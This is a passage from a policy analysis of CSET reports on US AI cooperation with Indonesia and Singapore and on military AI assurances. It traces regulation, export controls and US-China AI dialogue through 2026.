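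The exact ratio is uncertain. Goode and colleagues date the first commitment to 2020 and do not say how long either commitment was meant to last. If the money covered three years, the ratio would be about 6, and Singapore would still be ahead, but by much less than the study claims.

### Where both countries stand in 2026

In 2022, Indonesia's parliament passed the data protection law that was stalled in 2021. The country still lacked a binding framework for AI in mid-2026, when Noer and Putra (2026) described a patchwork of ministerial rules, guidelines and older laws in *Consolidation Without Completion*. They argue that these laws do not yet deal with newer risks, such as AI agents whose decisions an institution cannot properly monitor.

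Indonesia's government has been working on two presidential regulations, one for a national AI roadmap and one for AI ethics. The roadmap is meant to put the 2020 strategy into practice, according to the OECD's entry on the *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). Asia News Network's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* reported a delay, and in June 2026 the draft was still waiting for President Prabowo Subianto's signature, according to The Star's *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). In September a deputy minister said the government had designed the roadmap to run from 2026 to 2029 and was still preparing the ethics rules, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The draft ethics rules sort AI systems by risk, as the European Union does, but rely mainly on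 organisations to assess themselves. Noer and Putra think this suits Indonesia because its regulators could not enforce anything stricter.

Infrastructure has grown faster than regulation. Indonesia has 196 data centres, and the government wants to raise their capacity from 600 megawatts to 1,650 by the end of 2026. Some of the demand comes from Singapore, where tighter rules and limited supply have pushed operators towards the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

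The talent shortage that Goode and Kim stressed remains. AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, lists it among Indonesia's main bottlenecks, along with low research spending and strained power grids. It warns that the country could remain a consumer of AI that others build. High-technology goods made up 8.7% of Indonesia's manufactured exports in 2024, a smaller share than a decade earlier. In Singapore, the share was roughly 60%. This contrast is much like the one between the adoption and investment figures, and it suggests that investment was the better guide to which country would earn money from AI.

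Indonesia also continues to deal with both China and the United States. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier (Pernando, 2026, *Indonesia Jadi Pendiri Organisasi AI Dunia, Roadmap Disiapkan*). The American company CoreWeave plans to build three data centres in Indonesia.

Nine months after Goode and colleagues published their study, Singapore replaced the strategy they had analysed. Its National AI Strategy 2.0, from December 2023, set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, about three times the number at the time, and in the 2024 budget the government promised more than S$1 billion for AI over five years. The target counts only AI specialists, so it can't be compared with the earlier demand for 60,000 technology workers of all kinds. By June 2026, Singapore and Malaysia were securing billions of dollars from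 global technology companies, while Indonesia had progressed more slowly, according to The Star.

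## What the reports ask of the United States and its partners

All three of Kim's CSET reports advise the American government. Indonesia and Singapore are partners of the United States but not treaty allies, so Washington has to ensure that they benefit from cooperating. The military report's recommendations also depend on cooperation from China, which has little reason to accept American promises without proof.

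### Offering Indonesia an alternative to China

China worked with Indonesia through both its government and its companies. Between 2012 and 2018 it signed 66 treaties with Indonesia, mostly on infrastructure, the economy, and science and technology. The United States left most of this work to its companies. Goode and Kim want Washington to negotiate its own high-level technology agreements, building on the Democracy Technology Partnership Act, a 2021 bill to coordinate standards, research and export controls among democracies. But they don't say what an agreement with Indonesia would contain, or what it would add to what American companies already provided.

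Goode and Kim are more specific about education. They want American universities, community colleges and vocational schools to recruit at the State Department's EducationUSA fairs, and consultants to help students with visas. They also want Congress to give more money to American Corners, which links the US embassy with nine Indonesian universities. They expect graduates either to work in the United States or to go home and work for American companies, taking American standards for responsible AI with them. Graduates who stay in America would do little to ease Indonesia's shortage of engineers, though. China also offers scholarships that cost Indonesian students nothing.

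The United States had dealt with Indonesia on cybersecurity mainly through ASEAN. Goode and Kim propose adding a direct partnership on cyber regulation, data privacy and the security of public systems. They also want the United States to help Indonesia set limits on state and corporate surveillance before the technology becomes widespread. Jakarta's provincial government had already connected more than 5,000 street cameras, and an Indonesian company, Nodeflux, supplied surveillance technology to the police. Some of the demand for surveillance was therefore domestic, and keeping Chinese suppliers out would not have removed it.

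The main obstacle is Indonesia's foreign policy, which Goode and Kim describe as "a million friends, zero enemies". Indonesia signed its training agreement with Huawei after the United States had banned the company and pressed its partners to keep it out of their 5G networks. Goode and Kim recognise this as a limit on American pressure. They still argue that Indonesia may be unable to please everyone for long, since it has cyber agreements with both Australia and China, which disagree about how the internet should be governed. But an agreement on training or crime doesn't force a country to choose between those views, and in 2026 Indonesia was still working with both Washington and Beijing.

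### Working with Singapore on its own terms

Singapore already had money and AI rules, so Goode and colleagues propose a more equal exchange. The U.S. and Singaporean governments would promote shared AI norms in international bodies, and Washington would support Singapore's leadership on technology within ASEAN.

Their precedent is cybersecurity. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to sign up to the United Nations' 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Singapore then put about $22 million into a centre that trains other members' emergency response teams and studies how to apply the norms. The same approach could work for AI, but the precedent shows only that Singapore can get its neighbours to endorse principles and attend training, not that they follow the principles when doing so is against their interests.

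For talent, Goode and colleagues suggest scholarships modelled on the State Department's science exchange with Indonesia. They consider this urgent because Singapore had a talent exchange agreement with the Chinese city of Shenzhen and apparently nothing similar with the United States. They acknowledge that the Shenzhen agreement is vaguely worded, so it may not give China much of an advantage. They also warn that the United States has no streamlined immigration route for foreign AI workers. Since Singapore and the United States are both short of these workers, an exchange helps both only if people learn something abroad and then return.

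The United States was planning a National AI Research Resource to provide data and computing power, and Goode and colleagues think it could learn from Singapore's AI Makerspace. The Makerspace, which opened in November 2019, gives companies open datasets, pre-trained models and other tools. This is perhaps the easiest proposal to carry out, because sharing lessons requires no visas and doesn't oblige Singapore to choose a side.

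The reports firmly advise Washington not to expect Singapore to choose between the United States and China, because Singapore would resist the pressure and the United States could lose cooperation that benefits both countries. Singapore had said that it did not want to be part of an American strategy against China, and had urged the Biden administration to concentrate on trade.

### Assurances about military AI

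Hoffman and Kim propose three international measures, which CSET's one-page summary presents as ways to reassure other countries:

- explain publicly how the United States limits the risks of AI that supports decisions
- develop technical safeguards and good practice with other countries
- hold back from offensive operations that use or target AI where the risk of escalation is high

The United States should also encourage China to take similar precautions "to the extent possible", according to CSET's executive summary. Both countries benefit when Chinese warning systems fail less often, because a false alarm puts American lives at risk too.

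Neither side can easily check what the other has done. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't show whether a commander's software includes a confidence measure, or whether someone has since removed it. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* describes the same problem among commercial developers. An outside auditor may need access to the model, which is the developer's most valuable property. Without access, the auditor can't be confident that the developer tested that model or left it unchanged afterwards. The paper proposes building verification into AI chips. An armed force would probably be far less willing than a company to admit an auditor, or to trust a rival's chips.

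Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. If a military explains how it detects tampering, an attacker learns what to avoid. It is much safer to publish which decisions AI may not make, who must approve an action and how leaders train. For unofficial talks between experts, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* similarly suggests subjects that carry little risk of leaking sensitive information. But a government can publish a rule about approvals and ignore it in a crisis, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Publishing the rule could still be worthwhile, because it gives the country's own officers and legislators a standard to enforce even if a rival doesn't believe it.

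Because spying can look like preparation for an attack, a promise of restraint in offensive operations would reassure a rival only if it also covered spying, which neither power is likely to give up. Hoffman and Kim ask for restraint only when the risk of escalation is significant, which also leaves each side to judge its own operations. A narrower promise to stay out of nuclear warning and command systems would be clearer and so easier to keep.

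CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) calls for the two countries to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared confidence-building measures. Hoffman and Kim's order, with unilateral steps first, seems more realistic because the United States can explain its own safeguards without waiting for China to agree. But only joint measures could give either side much insight into the other's systems.

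### Why the country reports treat China differently

In their 2021 report, Goode and Kim treat Indonesia largely as a country that the United States might lose to China. They warn that Indonesia could become subject to Beijing's plans for AI supremacy, and the last part of their conclusion is about "thwarting anti-democratic influence". In 2023, Goode and colleagues tell Washington not to use Singapore as a tool in its contest with China.

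Goode and Kim knew about Indonesia's neutrality, so it can't explain the difference between the two reports. They open with an Indonesian diplomat's remark: "We do not wish to choose between China and the United States." They treat this position as a risk, while the later report accepts Singapore's neutrality as a condition of working together.

Other differences between the countries explain more. Indonesia had few AI rules and a stalled data protection law, so Chinese companies and officials had more room to shape standards there than in Singapore, which had written its own. Yet by some measures Singapore was closer to China. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly supplied products for learning Chinese to 94% of Singapore's primary and secondary schools, and in a 2020 survey Singapore showed the highest trust in Chinese companies. Applying the Indonesia report's reasoning to these facts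 could easily have produced a more alarmed report about Singapore.

Singapore and the United States signed a technology partnership in October 2021 and expanded it in March 2022, so the later report had more cooperation to build on. Singapore also insisted most strongly on its neutrality in the months before that report was published.

Goode and Kim worked on both studies, while Deng worked only on the second, which also had different reviewers. Deng or a reviewer may have influenced its tone, but there is no evidence either way. Kim has not published anything describing a change of mind, and a difference between two joint reports is not evidence of one.

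The contrast between the reports is also only partial. Goode and Kim wanted to assure Indonesia that America's interest went beyond China. Goode and colleagues cite China's agreements as a reason to hurry and hope that Singapore will offer its neighbours an alternative to China's use of AI for surveillance. Most likely, both reports start from the same US-China rivalry, but the later one deals with a government that had said more clearly what it would not accept.

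### Later dealings with Singapore and Indonesia

The reports' documented reach is modest. CNBC cited the Singapore study, and Elbaum and Panter cited the military one. Some later policies resemble the recommendations, but that doesn't mean the reports caused them.

In October 2023, seven months after the Singapore report, the two governments began a Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists a working group on AI governance, joint funding for research on safe AI, and a plan to explore certificates for AI professionals that both countries would recognise. The governments had also finished mapping an American AI risk management framework against AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The mapping shows companies which requirements the frameworks share. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the US to Deepen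 Cooperation In AI* (2023) describes the mapping as the first successful exercise of its kind between the two countries.

This is close to what Goode and colleagues wanted, but they note that the governments had promised compatible AI frameworks in October 2022, before the report came out. The official accounts of the dialogue do not mention the report.

Officials published a set of shared AI principles in June 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2024). They held a second dialogue that July and agreed to extend the mapping to generative AI, arrange cooperation between their AI safety institutes and train officials from across Southeast Asia, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024). The certificates no longer appear among the AI projects, and the research funding was still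 to be explored. A third dialogue was due in the United States in 2025, but it is unclear whether it took place.

In May 2024 the two defence ministries also signed an agreement to adopt commercial technology, with joint projects on maritime security and defence against drones. The two countries reached a defence agreement on AI in July, according to The Star's *Singapore and US strengthen defence ties with new AI agreement* (2024). The 2023 report had found little sign that Singapore wanted AI for military purposes, but these agreements soon made that finding out of date.

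By 2026 Washington was moving away from the report's advice on neutrality. In August, CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reported on a draft American letter about Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition. The draft describes signing the coalition's declaration as a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription".

In mid-November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia and three other countries. Washington considers the risk that chips will pass through Singapore and Indonesia to China "higher-than-normal" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). In one case, investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, illegally sent billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that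 the United States had given it little help with the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

Singapore's prime minister offered to help with American checks on companies there, and a senior State Department official praised the country's cooperation. Goode and colleagues had expected Singapore to resist being drawn into the contest with China, but it was more accommodating about the chip rules, probably because its data centres need American chips.

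In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Widodo raised relations between the United States and Indonesia to a comprehensive strategic partnership, which covers far more than technology. Washington also continued to work on cybersecurity through ASEAN, and the two held a sixth joint policy dialogue in October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

Both country reports rely on student exchange, which became less dependable. The State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews in May 2025 and resumed about three weeks later with wider checks of applicants' social media. In June nearly all the members of the board that oversees Fulbright resigned, accusing the Trump administration of overriding their selections. Fulbright is the programme behind the Indonesian science exchange. Goode and Kim had worried that too few Indonesians would apply, but by 2025 American policy was also an obstacle.

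### Later talks on military AI

The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. According to Perry World House, both the declaration and the draft text of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons refer to automation bias. Hoffman and Kim share this concern, but the UN group deals with weapons, while much of their concern is about software that advises leaders.

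Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement matches Hoffman and Kim's suggestion that some areas might exclude AI altogether. But AI could still supply the information on which a human decides, so the agreement does little to prevent inadvertent escalation.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Business Times' *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on US$30 billion* (2026) and *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

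An incident channel could help most with accidental escalation, because a government could use it to explain quickly that a system had failed. But a government planning an attack could send the same message, so the other side would need some reason to believe it. Earlier explanations of safeguards, of the kind Hoffman and Kim recommend, might help provide one.

It is also unclear how far the channel will cover armed forces. The first round of the dialogue took place within trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving either country's AI models. As of mid-November, the next round had not taken place, and neither government had made clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China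 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter more to Hoffman and Kim's scenarios, because military commanders would probably be the first to see a failure.
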